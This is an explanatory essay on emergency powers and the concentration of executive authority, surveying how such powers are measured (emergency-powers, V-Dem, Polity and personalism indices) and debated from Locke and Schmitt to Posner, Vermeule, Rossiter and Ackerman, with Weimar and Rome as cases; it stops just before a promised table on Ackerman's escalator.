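# Emergency Powers and the Concentration of Executive Authority in Democracies and Autocracies

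## What emergency powers are and how concentrated power is measured

Emergency powers are powers that a government gains, or may use more freely, when someone in authority declares a crisis or claims that one exists. Typical examples are curfews, bans on assembly, searches without a warrant, censorship and the use of soldiers at home. A state of emergency is the formal declaration that brings such powers into force. It usually shifts authority towards the executive, which consists of the head of government or state and the officials, police and armed forces under that person. It also usually weakens some executive constraints, meaning the legislatures, courts, parties, officials and publics that can block or punish what the executive does.

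Emergency declarations are common. In *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, the economists Bjørnskov and Voigt report that about 90 percent of constitutions contain emergency provisions and that at least 137 countries declared an emergency between 1985 and 2014. The introduction to their book *State of Emergency* gives the same number for 1985 to 2019, so it is best read as a minimum. At the beginning of May 2020, 99 countries were in a declared constitutional emergency.

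The usual argument for these powers is that one person or a small cabinet can act quickly, for example by ordering an evacuation while a parliament is still assembling. The usual argument against them is that rulers can abuse them. Rafael Trujillo became president of the Dominican Republic in 1930 and ruled for decades. When a hurricane struck soon after he took office, he used it as a pretext to seize bank accounts, levy emergency taxes and impose martial law.

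### Where the powers come from

Some emergency powers are written into the constitution. Scholars use the term "emergency constitution" for the clauses that set out who may declare an emergency, when and with whose consent, and what powers the declaration grants. France adopted the first modern one in 1795, and the model spread through Spain to Latin America.

Other powers come from ordinary statute. *Binding the Bound* (Weiss 2021) describes how American governors made pandemic rules on their own under state laws that gave them virtually all emergency rulemaking power. Statutes are easier to change than constitutions, and a legislature can rewrite one during the crisis it was meant for.

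Sometimes a government claims an inherent authority that no text grants, as in Denmark. Its constituent assembly considered a general emergency clause in 1849 but rejected it, according to an article on the constitutional law site Verfassungsblog. The constitution grants a limited power for times when parliament cannot meet, and otherwise the Danish state relies on an unwritten principle of necessity. Bjørnskov and Voigt still list Denmark's 1953 constitution among those with emergency provisions, presumably because of that limited power, so a constitution can be on their list even if it grants very little emergency power.

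Rule by decree differs from rule under a declared emergency, though the two often go together. A decree is an order with the force of law that the executive issues without a legislative vote. Some leaders can issue decrees in ordinary times, and those who govern this way may never have to meet the conditions, approvals and time limits that come with a declared emergency. Bjørnskov and Voigt, studying the pandemic for *State of Emergency*, concluded that governments used decrees and declarations as substitutes for each other. Counting declarations will therefore miss some emergency government. In May 2020, several countries beyond the 99 were in effect under a state of emergency without having declared one.

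### Who loses power and who gains it

"Concentration of power" can refer to three shifts that need not happen together. Power can move from the legislature and the courts to the executive. Within the executive, it can move from a cabinet, party or army to one person. Personalism is the degree to which one leader controls decisions and appointments. Power can also move between the state and private firms, in either direction, as when a government commandeers factories or comes to depend on companies for work it cannot do itself. With artificial intelligence, this third shift involves AI developers, the companies or state projects that build the most capable models.

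An executive can gain power over the legislature without its leader gaining power within the executive, and the reverse can also happen. A prime minister may gain sweeping powers at parliament's expense but still answer to a cabinet and party that can quickly remove them. A dictator may purge the generals who put him in office without taking any power from a legislature that was already a rubber stamp. Research has not always distinguished these cases. The literature survey in *Maximizing the Reliability of Cross-National Measures of Presidential Power* found studies that treat "presidential power" and "executive power" as direct synonyms, without discussing how they might differ.

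Scholars disagree about whether power between the branches moves only one way. According to Chaisty and Power's *Does Power Always Flow to the Executive?* (2021), some specialists on presidential systems imply that executive power is already so high that it can hardly rise further under democracy, while others insist that reformers in a legislature can gain power at the expense of even the most entrenched executive.

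### Six questions for every emergency constitution

Bjørnskov and Voigt argue that any emergency constitution must answer six questions, at least by implication: what conditions justify a state of emergency, who declares it, who ends it, who monitors whether the measures are legal, what powers it grants, and who exercises them.

Drafters have widened the list of conditions that justify declaring an emergency. In 1950, about 7 percent of constitutions with emergency provisions named disasters as grounds, and by 2017 almost 38 percent did. The share naming war rose from 32 to 49 percent over the same period. Economic grounds remain rare, appearing in under 8 percent.

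The share of countries with an emergency constitution that let the head of state declare an emergency rose from 59 percent in 1950 (22 of 37) to 81 percent in 2017 (129 of 159). Bjørnskov and Voigt trace the rise to the countries that became independent in the 1950s and 1960s, most of which wrote the power into their new constitutions. The rise is therefore weak evidence that older states gave their heads of state more power than before. The figures also include ceremonial heads of state who sign what a cabinet gives them. Over the same period, the share of emergency constitutions that require another body to approve the declaration also rose, from 44 to 56 percent.

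In the Roman Republic, emergency powers lapsed after six months. The modern equivalent is a sunset clause, which ends a power on a fixed date unless it is renewed. In 1979, a little under 19 percent of the constitutions surveyed set a time limit and required the legislature to approve any extension. By 2017, the share had reached 36 percent.

Legislatures or courts monitor the use of emergency powers. In the French tradition of the state of siege, the legislature does this during the emergency, while in the British tradition of martial law, the regular courts judge the government's actions afterward. The head of the executive usually exercises the powers, but under a state of siege the military does much of the work. Bjørnskov and Voigt know of no dataset that tracks either the monitoring or the exercise of these powers over time.

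Emergency powers range from a general grant of "all powers necessary" to long lists of specific powers. Among countries with emergency provisions, about 70 percent allowed the suspension of rights in 1950, and 69 percent did in 2017. Between 1979 and 2010, the share of constitutions that name rights that cannot be suspended in an emergency, or include a similar statement, grew from 5 to almost 26 percent. Some constitutions permit forced loans, forced labour or legal immunity for officials. Armenia's 1995 constitution barred votes of no confidence during an emergency. Others restrain the government, for instance by forbidding constitutional amendments until the emergency ends.

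### The Index of Emergency Powers

Bjørnskov and Voigt built the Index of Emergency Powers to compare 351 constitutions, some in force and some defunct. The index is the average of six components, each scored from 0 (the tightest limits on the executive) to 1 (no effective limits). When a constitution provides for several kinds of emergency, the researchers code the kind that gives the government the most power.

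An invented constitution shows the arithmetic:

| Component | What the invented constitution provides | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | The head of government declares an emergency alone | 1 |
| Approval | The wording on who must approve is vague | 0.33 |
| Conditions | An economic emergency is sufficient grounds | 0.67 |
| Dissolution | No one may dissolve parliament during an emergency | 0 |
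| Rights | The government may suspend all rights | 1 |
| Censorship and expropriation | Censorship is allowed, seizing property without due compensation is not | 0.5 |

The scores add up to 3.5, and dividing by six gives 0.58. That is well above the average of roughly 0.31, between Kenya's constitution of 2010 (0.55) and Guinea's of the same year (0.66), and below Hungary's of 2011 (0.71). The first three components measure how easily a government can declare a state of emergency, and the last three measure the powers it gains under one. This constitution scores 0.67 on the first three and 0.5 on the last three.

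Now suppose the drafters add a clause that parliament must approve every declaration. The approval score drops to 0 and the index falls by 0.05 to 0.53, though many constitutional lawyers would consider the change larger than that. Bjørnskov and Voigt weight the components equally because no accepted theory ranks them. That is a fair reason, but it means that small gaps between countries should not count for much. Hungary's 2011 constitution is a reason for caution, because in the same chapter it has one of the higher scores mentioned and also belongs to a cluster labeled "strong legislature", whose average is 0.23.

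The index omits three of the six questions: who can end an emergency, who monitors it and who exercises the powers. A constitution with a strict sixty-day limit therefore gets the same score as an otherwise identical one with no limit. By definition, the index also excludes statutes, decrees and unwritten conventions. The researchers chose constitutional text because politicians cannot easily change it when a crisis comes.

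Democracies and autocracies have the same average, 0.31. Bjørnskov and Voigt offer three possible explanations: autocrats may have enough power already, they may ignore the limits at no political cost, or drafters everywhere may have converged on a common template. They report that the evidence goes against the first. Testing the second requires data on how governments behave. In *Covid and the Constitution*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026) found that unlawful emergencies during the pandemic were substantially more likely among democracies, and that more permissive emergency provisions went with a higher risk of unlawful behaviour. In their earlier work, an emergency counts as unconstitutional if the government breaks the rules for declaring it, exceeds its powers during it or keeps it going past the maximum term. One pandemic may not be typical, but these findings show that a country's constitution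 is not a reliable guide to how its government behaves.

### Scoring democracy and executive constraints

Regime type means what kind of democracy or autocracy a country is. The most widely used scores now come from V-Dem, the Varieties of Democracy project at the University of Gothenburg. V-Dem sorts countries into closed autocracies, electoral autocracies, electoral democracies and liberal democracies, and also gives each country a set of scores between 0 and 1.

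Much of this rests on expert judgment. As V-Dem explains, anyone can look up whether a legislature has the legal right to investigate the executive, for example, but it takes someone who knows the country to say whether it actually does so. Typically five or more experts answer each question by choosing a category on a short scale. A statistical model then estimates the value behind their answers, giving more weight to experts who prove reliable and correcting for differences in strictness, since one expert's 2 may be another's 3. To detect these differences, V-Dem has some experts rate several countries or judge the same hypothetical cases. Users get a best estimate and a range around it.

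Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues (2026), in *V-Dem Methodology v16*, give the formula for combining the results. Let P be the score for electoral democracy and L the score for civil liberties, the rule of law and checks on the executive. The liberal democracy score is then

0.25 × P^1.585 + 0.25 × L + 0.5 × P^1.585 × L

Because of the multiplied term, checks on the executive affect the score more where elections are real. If a country's elections stay unchanged, with P at 0.8, and L falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the score drops from 0.72 to 0.54.

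The liberal democracy score includes executive constraints, so a finding that liberal democracies constrain their executives better is partly true by definition. Testing the claim properly requires measuring elections and constraints separately. The yearly scores also describe a country as it stood on 31 December, so an emergency that began in March and ended in October may barely affect them.

The older alternative is Polity, which the Center for Systemic Peace's *The Polity Project* describes as a scale from -10 for hereditary monarchy to +10 for consolidated democracy. Countries scoring +6 or above count as democracies, those scoring -6 or below as autocracies, and those in between as "anocracies", or mixed regimes. One component of the score is a seven-point scale of executive constraints. WeSISpedia's *Executive Constraints Concept. Polity IV* defines 1 as unlimited executive authority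 and 7 as a system in which the bodies that check the executive have at least as much power as it does. The scale covers institutionalised limits on chief executives, "whether individuals or collectivities", so it measures constraints on the executive branch and is a poor guide to how much power the leader holds personally.

The United States shows how far such scores can diverge. V-Dem lowered its liberal democracy score from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025, with a range of 0.51 to 0.62, and found some of the largest falls in constraints on the executive. The Center for Systemic Peace, which produces the Polity scores, codes American executive authority as unlimited as of 20 January 2025, the lowest of its seven grades, and the country as a whole at 0. Yet *The Persistence of Diminished Democracy in a Second Trump Presidency*, Bright Line Watch's survey of experts on American democracy, reports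 that respondents saw judicial checks on the executive improve after September 2025, possibly because of a Supreme Court decision on tariffs. That is hard to reconcile with Polity's lowest grade. Polity's regular data also stop in 2018, its US government funding ended in 2020, and the Center warns that codings of unfolding events are tentative, so V-Dem is the safer source for recent years.

The political scientists Little and Meng argued in 2024 that pessimism about democracy worldwide leads V-Dem's experts to give countries lower ratings. *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 334 V-Dem experts, 88 percent of whom thought global democracy had declined over the past decade. Half answered a question about the global trend before one about their own country, and the other half answered in the reverse order. On a scale of 0 to 1, the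 average rating of the national trend was 0.31 among experts who answered the global question first and 0.35 among the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Answering the global question first did make experts significantly more pessimistic about local restaurants.

This is reassuring up to a point. Only about a fifth of V-Dem's experts took part, several of the researchers work on V-Dem, and one survey question is much less likely to make experts pessimistic than years of bad news. Other biases may have the opposite effect. Bush and Platas (2025), in *National Identity and Democracy Ratings*, found that experts who are nationals of a country mostly rate it more favourably than outsiders do. And because experts join, leave and revise old ratings, V-Dem's *Download the data* (2026) cautions against comparing scores across editions of the dataset. A large fall across several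 indicators is much stronger evidence of real change than a small shift in one country's score.

### Scoring personal power

Personalism needs its own measure, and Escribà-Folch and Timoneda explain in *Personalism in Dictatorships* why early attempts to measure it failed. Some researchers used Polity's constraints score, which captures only institutional limits and hardly varies among dictatorships. Others used a leader's years in office, but long tenure may be a result of personal power as much as a sign of it.

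The index they use, built by Geddes, Wright and Frantz, relies on eight observable signs in each year of a dictator's rule. Four concern the party and civilian offices:

- access to office depends on personal loyalty
- the leader has created a new support party since taking power
- the leader controls appointments to the party's executive committee
- that committee is absent or a rubber stamp

The other four concern the security forces:

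- the leader personally controls the security apparatus
- the leader promotes loyal officers or forces others to retire
- the leader creates a paramilitary unit or new security force loyal to himself
- the leader imprisons or kills officers from other groups without a fair trial

A statistical model turns the answers into a score from 0 to 1. The questions are more concrete than a general one about how constrained a ruler is, but someone must still judge whether a committee merely approves whatever it is given.

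The data cover only dictatorships, from 1946 to 2010. They can show whether a dictator gained more personal power after a crisis, but not whether a president or prime minister in a democracy sidelined the cabinet. Shifts of power between governments and companies are even harder to measure. Polity deliberately excludes them because it records only central government and the political groups that act within its authority, and the only related item in the Index of Emergency Powers is the right to seize property without due compensation.

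## The view that law cannot bind an executive in a crisis

A long line of writers has doubted that law can control a government in a crisis at all, and the gap between constitutional text and what governments did in the pandemic would not surprise them. They argue, roughly, that nobody can foresee every emergency, so nobody can write adequate rules for one in advance. When an emergency comes, they say, legislatures and courts are too slow and know too little to direct the response. In their view, the executive therefore decides what to do, and any restraint on it comes from politics rather than law. John Locke and Alexander Hamilton, two of the writers quoted most often in support of this view, stop well short of that conclusion.

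### Locke and Hamilton

In Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), prerogative is the ruler's power to act for the public good "without the prescription of the law, and sometimes even against it". Locke argues that rulers need this power because legislatures are not always sitting, have too many members to move quickly, and cannot foresee everything. He adds that following a law rigidly can do harm, as when an official refuses to pull down an innocent man's house to stop a fire next door from spreading.

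But Locke attaches conditions. Where no law covers a case, the executive may use its discretion until the legislature can conveniently meet. If rulers abuse some part of the prerogative, the people may limit it by statute, which takes nothing that rightfully belonged to the ruler. Locke also warns that when good rulers break the law for good reasons, nobody objects, and a worse successor then cites the precedent. His account is weakest on enforcement. If a king who decides when parliament meets abuses his power, there is "no judge on earth" between him and parliament, and the people can only "appeal to heaven", which in practice means resistance.

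Hamilton wrote *The Federalist 23* in December 1787 to win support for the proposed US Constitution. He argued that the powers needed for common defence "ought to exist without limitation", because the dangers to a nation are infinite in number and kind. He was defending the powers of the federal government as a whole against those who wanted to leave them with the states, though out of context the quotation can seem to justify unlimited presidential power. The Constitution gives several of the powers he lists, such as raising armies and equipping fleets, to Congress. Hamilton put off the question of how to divide them, and told readers to reject any constitution whose internal structure made it unsafe to trust with such powers. His essay therefore supports the claim that emergencies are unforeseeable, but gives little support for an unchecked executive.

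### Schmitt on the exception

The German jurist Carl Schmitt (1888–1985) gave the view its most radical form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt* reconstructs the argument of his *Political Theology* (1922). Someone has to decide what general rules require in a particular case, and the rules presuppose a more or less normal situation. Officials who keep applying them in an extreme emergency will get haphazard results and may obstruct action that would end it. Since no one can know in advance what the emergency will be or what it will take to end it, the law can at most name who decides whether one exists. For Schmitt, the sovereign is whoever can in fact suspend the law on that ground and then restore order by force, even if the constitution does not recognise that person.

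The Encyclopedia raises two objections. First, legal systems have rules about who may decide as well as what to decide, so a decision can be lawful even if no rule dictated it. Second, in many Western democracies nobody could successfully suspend the whole legal order, yet these countries obviously have legal orders.

The reasoning also has a gap, because a legislature can limit emergency powers without foreseeing every measure an emergency will require. It cannot know which roads the police will have to close in a flood, but it can provide that closures lapse after thirty days unless it renews them, and that torture remains a crime throughout. Schmitt would reply that any fixed limit might prove fatal in some emergency. That may be true in the most extreme case, but governments declare most emergencies over much less.

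Schmitt's theory also implies that in a divided society, where people disagree about what counts as normal, the sovereign must side with one group's idea of normality and suppress the others, by force if necessary. Schmitt joined the Nazis after Hitler came to power in 1933 and wrote a defence of Hitler's killing of political opponents. Scholars still dispute how far his ideas, rather than ambition, led him to do so.

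Schmitt's (1926) most useful contribution is the distinction in *Dictatorship* between commissarial and sovereign dictators. A commissarial dictator takes office under the existing constitution, with exceptional powers to restore the normal state of affairs, as the early Roman dictators did. A sovereign dictator rules after the old constitution has gone and uses unlimited power to create a new order. Schmitt's examples of the second kind include the assembly that wrote Germany's constitution in 1919 and revolutionary parties that claim to act for the people and decide for themselves when the people are ready to speak. The distinction does not show how to stop someone appointed to restore the constitution from replacing it.

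### Posner and Vermeule's mechanism

The American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule discarded most of Schmitt's philosophy and kept his observation that legislatures and courts "come too late". *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State* (2009) tested this observation on the US responses to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the financial crisis of 2008. Their book *The Executive Unbound* (2010) extended the argument to ordinary times.

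On this view, legislators have little reason to prepare for an emergency before a crisis, because nobody yet knows who would gain from the preparations and so no group pushes for them. A scandal can change this for a while. After Watergate, Congress passed several laws to restrain presidents, but the coalition behind them broke up and later Congresses rarely enforced them.

In a crisis, officials act at once under whatever old law they can find. In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt regulated the banks under a 1917 statute on trading with the enemy. In 2008 officials relied on a 1932 statute that let the Federal Reserve, the central bank, make emergency loans. The statute did not authorise them to take over the insurer AIG, so they structured the purchase as a loan.

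Next the executive asks for new powers. A legislature can usually resist by doing nothing, but a frightened public demands action, and the executive's proposal is the obvious one to vote on. Legislative leaders also fear being blamed if they block it and disaster follows. So they bargain, and Posner and Vermeule's rule of thumb is that an executive that asks for three steps gets two. In 2001 the White House sought open-ended authority to pre-empt terrorism, and Congress limited the use of force to those connected with the September attacks. In 2008 the Treasury wanted to spend $700 billion without judicial review. The House of Representatives voted down one version of the bill, and the final law added oversight and some judicial review. It also gave the Treasury powers it had not requested, including the power to buy stakes in banks.

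Courts act last because they must wait for someone to sue, and by the time they rule, the programme is running and may already have worked or failed. Judges also know that they have less information than the executive and lack the political standing to obstruct it while people are afraid. American courts said little about counterterrorism policy from 2001 to 2004. The Supreme Court's main rulings against the administration came in 2006 and 2008, when the sense of threat had faded and President George W. Bush had lost much of his credibility. Posner and Vermeule note that even then the Court did not order anyone's release.

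To their credit, they say what would have proved them wrong. Congress could, for instance, have rejected the bailout altogether, bought the mortgage assets through its own committees, or responded to the 2001 attacks with a law restricting presidents in future emergencies, like the one the law professor Bruce Ackerman later proposed. But these conditions are so demanding that almost any compromise counts in the theory's favour. The verdict also depends on the baseline, because Congress cut a good deal from what the White House asked for, yet the president came out of both crises with far more power than he had before. The evidence is also limited to two episodes in one country under one president.

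### Public opinion and the need to be believed

Posner and Vermeule argue that voters restrain presidents even when the law does not. Presidents want re-election, and those who cannot run again still care about their place in history.

The idea rests on a problem that Posner and Vermeule (2007) set out earlier in *The Credible Executive*. The public cannot judge whether a threat is real, and a president who wants power for its own sake will say the same things as an honest one. Voters may therefore withhold powers that they would give to a president they knew to be honest. To show that they are honest, presidents must do something that would set back a dishonest president's aims much more than their own, such as appointing opponents, disclosing information or accepting liability for abuses. These measures make presidents more credible but reduce their control. Franklin Roosevelt, for example,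 put two prominent Republicans in charge of the War and Navy departments, where they could raise the alarm if he strayed too far from the public interest.

Posner and Vermeule use the same idea to explain why the Bush administration claimed an inherent power to override statutes on surveillance and torture after 2001 but deferred to Congress in 2008. They attribute the change mostly to the president's loss of popularity, though they also note that financial rescues divide the public more over who gains and who pays.

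This account is weak because the political restraints it relies on depend on law. Fear of losing an election restrains a president only if the election takes place on time and the votes count, and liability for abuses requires a court willing to award damages. A ruler who can postpone the vote and jail editors has much less need to be believed. The theory may describe secure democracies reasonably well, but it gives little reason to expect political restraints to hold in insecure ones.

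### Gross: break the law openly and ask for approval

The legal scholar Oren Gross agrees that officials may sometimes have to act outside the law, but he wants the law to stay in force while they do. His *Chaos and Rules* (2003) proposes an "extra-legal measures" model, in which an official who believes that only an illegal act can avert disaster commits it, admits it publicly and leaves others to decide whether to ratify the act or punish the official. Uncertainty about the outcome is meant to make officials hesitate. Abraham Lincoln's conduct early in the Civil War roughly fits the model, because several of his measures were plainly or arguably illegal and Congress ratified them later.

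Gross's model differs from Schmitt's theory in giving the public the final judgment. Schmitt's sovereign suspends the law, so there is no law left to violate and no one to answer to. Under Gross's model, the act remains illegal and the official can still be punished. In a later book chapter, *Models of extra-legality*, Gross and Ní Aoláin (2009) distinguish their model from extra-legality rooted in political realism.

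The model depends heavily on officials being candid. An official who risks prosecution has a reason to keep quiet, and the Bush administration's warrantless surveillance stayed secret until the press exposed it in 2005. A frightened public may also approve almost anything. If it approves often enough, officials will stop expecting punishment and the deterrent will disappear. Locke had a similar fear about the precedents set by good princes.

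### Weimar's Article 48

The Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy from 1919 to 1933, is the classic test of this view. Article 48 of its constitution let the president take whatever measures were necessary, with the army's help if required, when public safety and order were seriously disturbed or endangered. He could temporarily suspend seven articles on basic rights, including personal liberty, free expression, assembly and property. He had to inform the parliament, the Reichstag, immediately and lift the measures if it demanded. The constitution also called for a law to settle the details and limits, but the Reichstag never passed one. Schmitt observed in 1926 that without it the president had much wider powers than a typical emergency law would have allowed. *The Impact of Exceptional Governance Measures on Democracy and Legal Systems* (Antal, 2025) discusses the philosopher Giorgio Agamben,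 according to whom German jurists coined the term "constitutional dictatorship" for these powers.

Friedrich Ebert, president from 1919 to 1925, used Article 48 136 times by the usual count, at first mainly against uprisings and later also against economic collapse. In 1923 a military commander acting under the article banned Saxony's state parliament from meeting, and a government commissioner dismissed Saxon ministers. But when the crisis passed, the Reichstag went back to making laws.

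The second crisis went differently under Paul von Hindenburg, president from 1925. In July 1930 the Reichstag used its right to have an emergency decree lifted. Hindenburg then dissolved the Reichstag and issued a revised version of the decree. By the figures historians usually cite, emergency decrees rose from 5 in 1930 to 44 in 1931 and 66 in 1932, while laws passed by the Reichstag fell from 98 to 34 and then to 5.

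On 28 February 1933, the day after an arsonist burned the Reichstag building, Hindenburg signed a decree that Hitler's cabinet had given him. It suspended the same seven articles "until further notice" and let the national government take over the powers of the states. The police arrested thousands of Communists and other opponents and held them without judicial review. In March the Reichstag, with its Communist members under arrest or in hiding, passed the Enabling Act, which let the cabinet make laws without parliament. The decree remained in force until the regime fell in 1945. In Schmitt's terms, Hitler used a commissarial power to establish a sovereign dictatorship.

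The written limits in Article 48 failed when they mattered most, which lends some support to the view that law cannot bind an executive in a crisis, but those limits were weak. The president alone decided when an emergency existed, the law meant to define his powers was missing, and he could dissolve the Reichstag, the only body entitled to overrule him. The failure of such a weak text does not show that a stronger one would have failed too. Ebert and Hindenburg also governed under the same article, so the text alone cannot explain why Ebert's emergencies ended and Hindenburg's did not. The difference was who held the office and whether a majority in the Reichstag was able and willing to govern.

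On balance, Weimar supports the view that legal limits need political backing to work. It also raises doubts about Posner and Vermeule's trust in public opinion, because the Nazis won almost 44 percent of the vote in the March 1933 election, which was held amid widespread intimidation.

### The first hours and the months that follow

The two sides disagree less about the first hours of a crisis than about what comes later. Hardly anyone thinks the US government should have waited for a vote before grounding aircraft on 11 September 2001. Posner and Vermeule concede that their opponents, whom they call Madisonians after the constitutional framer James Madison, allow the executive to act alone when it must, until Congress can meet. Congress authorised military force within a week of the attacks and passed the Patriot Act, which widened surveillance powers, in just over six weeks. Once a legislature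 has had time to act, slowness cannot explain why it defers to the executive. The executive's better information and legislators' fear of blame still might, but hearings, leaks and elections can reduce both over time.

David Dyzenhaus's *The Constitution of Law* (2006) argues that emergency government can remain within the rule of law if legislatures and judges insist on it. Dyzenhaus, a legal philosopher, worries less about open lawlessness than about "grey holes", where some legal procedure exists but is too weak to stop the government from doing as it pleases. He warns that judges who accept token legality in such cases will come to accept it in ordinary ones. Gross shares this fear but draws the opposite conclusion, that illegal acts should remain visibly illegal. Dyzenhaus is mainly arguing about what judges ought to do, so a sceptic can accept his argument and still predict that they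 won't do it.

Huq (2012), in *Binding the Executive (by Law or by Politics)*, challenges the prediction that law will not bind an executive in a crisis. On 25 September 2008, at the height of the financial panic, the Federal Reserve's chairman told congressional leaders that the Fed had reached the limits of its legal authority. As the meeting ended, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson went down on one knee before Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, and pleaded for Congress to act. Huq argues that Paulson would have had no reason to beg if law did not matter. He also notes that Congress blocked President Barack Obama's plan to empty the Guantánamo Bay prison by cutting off funding, and that Obama declined in 2011 to raise the federal debt limit on his own authority, although Posner and Vermeule publicly urged him to. Huq concludes that law and politics restrain presidents together, and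 that neither can replace the other.

Two of his three examples involve money that only Congress could provide, and the third involves a borrowing limit that Congress had set. Detention and surveillance are different, because a president can order them first and argue about the law afterwards. Bush may therefore have deferred in 2008 because he needed $700 billion and had no lawful way to get it alone, an explanation that Posner and Vermeule reject. The contrast also suggests that law binds an executive most reliably when the executive needs something that another body controls.

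Legal restraint on an executive often depends on officials obeying rules that nobody can easily force on them. Mortenson points out in *Law Matters, Even to the Executive* that many legal rules work only through what most people would call voluntary compliance. Presidents often comply, and courts sometimes make them change course months into a declared emergency, as the Supreme Court did over tariffs in 2026. But a late ruling does little for those already harmed. The first prisoners arrived at Guantánamo in January 2002, and the Supreme Court did not confirm until June 2008 that they had a constitutional right to challenge their detention in court.

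## The view that rules written in advance can contain emergency rule

Writers in a second tradition hope to prevent such delays by settling the most important questions before a crisis. They argue that even if drafters do not foresee every emergency, they can decide who may declare one, who will hold the extra powers, how long those powers last and who can take them away. *Legal and Extralegal Emergencies* calls these writers legalists, because they place legal constraints on emergency powers, and contrasts them with extralegalists, who think a serious enough crisis calls for action outside the law. The legalists' favourite example comes from ancient Rome.

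### The Roman dictatorship

Two consuls, elected for a year, led the executive of the Roman Republic, and each could veto the other. Officials called tribunes could block a consul's orders, and citizens could appeal against serious sentences. These checks protected Romans from another king but made it hard to run a war for survival. The Romans' solution, as the American political scientist Clinton Rossiter describes in *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948), was to give one man almost all executive power for a short time.

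The appointment usually took two or three days. The Senate, a council of leading citizens, decided that the Republic needed a dictator and asked the consuls to appoint one. One or both of them chose someone else, since a consul could not name himself. A further vote, largely a formality, gave the dictator his authority and defined his task. Bruce Ackerman, who has done most to update the Roman idea, points out that a consul who appointed a dictator gave up his own command, so he had good reason to resist unless the danger was real.

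A Roman dictator could raise as many troops as he liked, execute people without appeal and issue decrees that had the force of law while he held office. He had no colleague to veto him and did not have to answer afterwards for what he had done. But he could not draw public money without the Senate's consent, start an offensive war or judge civil lawsuits. He had to resign as soon as he had finished his task, and after six months at the latest.

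The tribunes could force out a dictator who stayed too long. In 363 BC the Romans appointed Lucius Manlius Imperiosus dictator to hammer in a sacred nail, a rite meant to end a plague. He decided that they had chosen him for his military talents and began to act as a war leader. All the tribunes opposed him, and he had to resign.

Rossiter counts about ninety dictatorships in three hundred years and finds none that broke the time limit. That record calls for some caution because much of the evidence for the early period comes from historians who wrote centuries later. Livy, the best known of them, admitted that he could not establish who the first dictator was. The Romans also appointed a dictator at least four times to deal with internal strife, and Rossiter thinks the ruling patricians used these dictators against the common people.

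Rossiter attributes much of the office's good record to its sacred character, but circumstances also helped. Early Romans fought only in summer, so six months was usually long enough to finish a war. The Senate kept control of the money, and the consuls and tribunes stayed in office, ready to take over again.

These conditions gradually disappeared. Popular leaders distrusted the office and won a right of appeal against the dictator's sentences by 300 BC and later a right for tribunes to veto him. Rome also began to fight distant wars that lasted all year. The last war dictator left office in 216 BC and the last dictator of any kind in 202 BC. In later crises the Senate told the consuls to see that the state came to no harm, which gave emergency power to the officials already in charge.

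The general Sulla revived the title in 82 BC after winning a civil war. A new law made him dictator with no time limit and gave him the task of reorganising the state. He eventually resigned, though nobody could have made him. Julius Caesar, who won the next civil war, held the title first for a few days, then for a year, then for ten years and finally, in 44 BC, for life. The Senate did not freely choose either man, because each had an army that had already beaten his opponents. The old rules had never been tested by a dictator whose soldiers were more loyal to him than to the Republic.

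### Machiavelli and Rossiter turn the example into rules

Niccolò Machiavelli, the Florentine political writer, argued in his *Discourses* on Livy (about 1517) that the dictatorship had not destroyed Roman liberty. He thought Caesar would have found another title if that one had not existed. He blamed long military commands, which gave generals time to win their soldiers' personal loyalty. He also compared the dictators with the Ten, a commission that the Romans appointed in about 451 BC to write new laws. The Ten also had a fixed term, but the consuls and tribunes stepped down for them, so nobody was left to stop them from becoming tyrants. On this account, a time limit works only if other officials remain in place to enforce it.

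Machiavelli wants emergency powers written into law mainly because he thinks a republic without them must either break its laws in a crisis or be ruined. Breaking the laws may do good at the time, "yet the precedent is pernicious", because people with bad aims will later use the same excuse. Gross would keep the necessary act illegal, whereas Machiavelli wants the law to provide a remedy so that nobody has to break it.

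After studying Weimar Germany, France, Britain and the United States, Rossiter set out eleven conditions for a "constitutional dictatorship". Three concern how it begins:

- it must be necessary to preserve the state and its constitution
- the people who will hold the power must not be the ones who decide to create it
- the government must arrange in advance for it to end

Four concern how it operates:

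- every use of power must have a legal basis
- nobody may change more than the crisis requires
- the measures must not be permanent
- the government must represent everyone who wants to defend the existing constitution

The last four concern how it ends:

- officials must answer for what they did
- someone other than the holders of power must decide when it is over
- it must stop when the crisis does
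- the country must return as nearly as possible to its earlier condition

Some of these conditions are much easier to enforce than others. A court can check whether the right body voted and whether a deadline has passed, but a government and its critics will dispute whether a measure was "necessary". Rossiter admitted that the demand for a representative government was often no more than a "pious hope". He made a large exception for Lincoln, who in effect appointed himself and, in Rossiter's view, had no alternative. He also wanted the American president's inherent emergency power left intact. That weakens his rule against self-appointment, since any later president can claim to be in Lincoln's position.

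Rossiter thought Weimar's Article 48 far too broad and preferred precise laws such as Britain's Emergency Powers Act of 1920, which set a limit of one month. Katz and McCubbins, in *Constitutions of Exception*, go further and argue that clauses allowing a government to suspend the constitution themselves threaten democratic stability. According to *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, only seventeen countries have ever dropped their emergency provisions, and all but Austria later adopted new ones.

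### Powers from the constitution or from statute

In 2004 the political theorists John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino distinguished a Roman model of emergency powers from a legislative one. In the Roman model, the constitution gives the executive exceptional powers for a limited time, and the executive must use them to restore the previous order. Summarising their work, Antal notes that the legal effects of a Roman dictator's decrees ended when he resigned.

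In the legislative model, the legislature grants emergency powers through ordinary statutes. It monitors how the executive uses them, investigates abuses and decides whether to extend or withdraw them. This allows it to tailor the powers to the crisis and revise them later. But a statute without a sunset clause stays in force until the legislature repeals it, and the majority that passed it usually supports the government.

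### Ackerman's escalator

Ackerman's 2004 proposal for responding to terrorism combines the Roman time limit with control by the legislature. He argued that even a devastating attack on New York or Washington would not put the terrorists in charge of the country, and that the greater danger was that frightened politicians would permanently destroy civil liberties. He thought the government needed to reassure the public, chiefly by detaining suspects on less evidence than criminal law requires, but only temporarily.

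Under Ackerman's proposal, the executive could act alone for a week, or for two if the legislature was not sitting. The emergency would then lapse unless a majority voted to continue it. In his short version for The American Prospect, each vote extends the emergency by two months, and the required majority rises from a simple one to 60 percent, then 70, then 80 for every later renewal. He calls this a "supermajoritarian escalator". The table shows how it would work in a chamber of 100 seats if every member voted.

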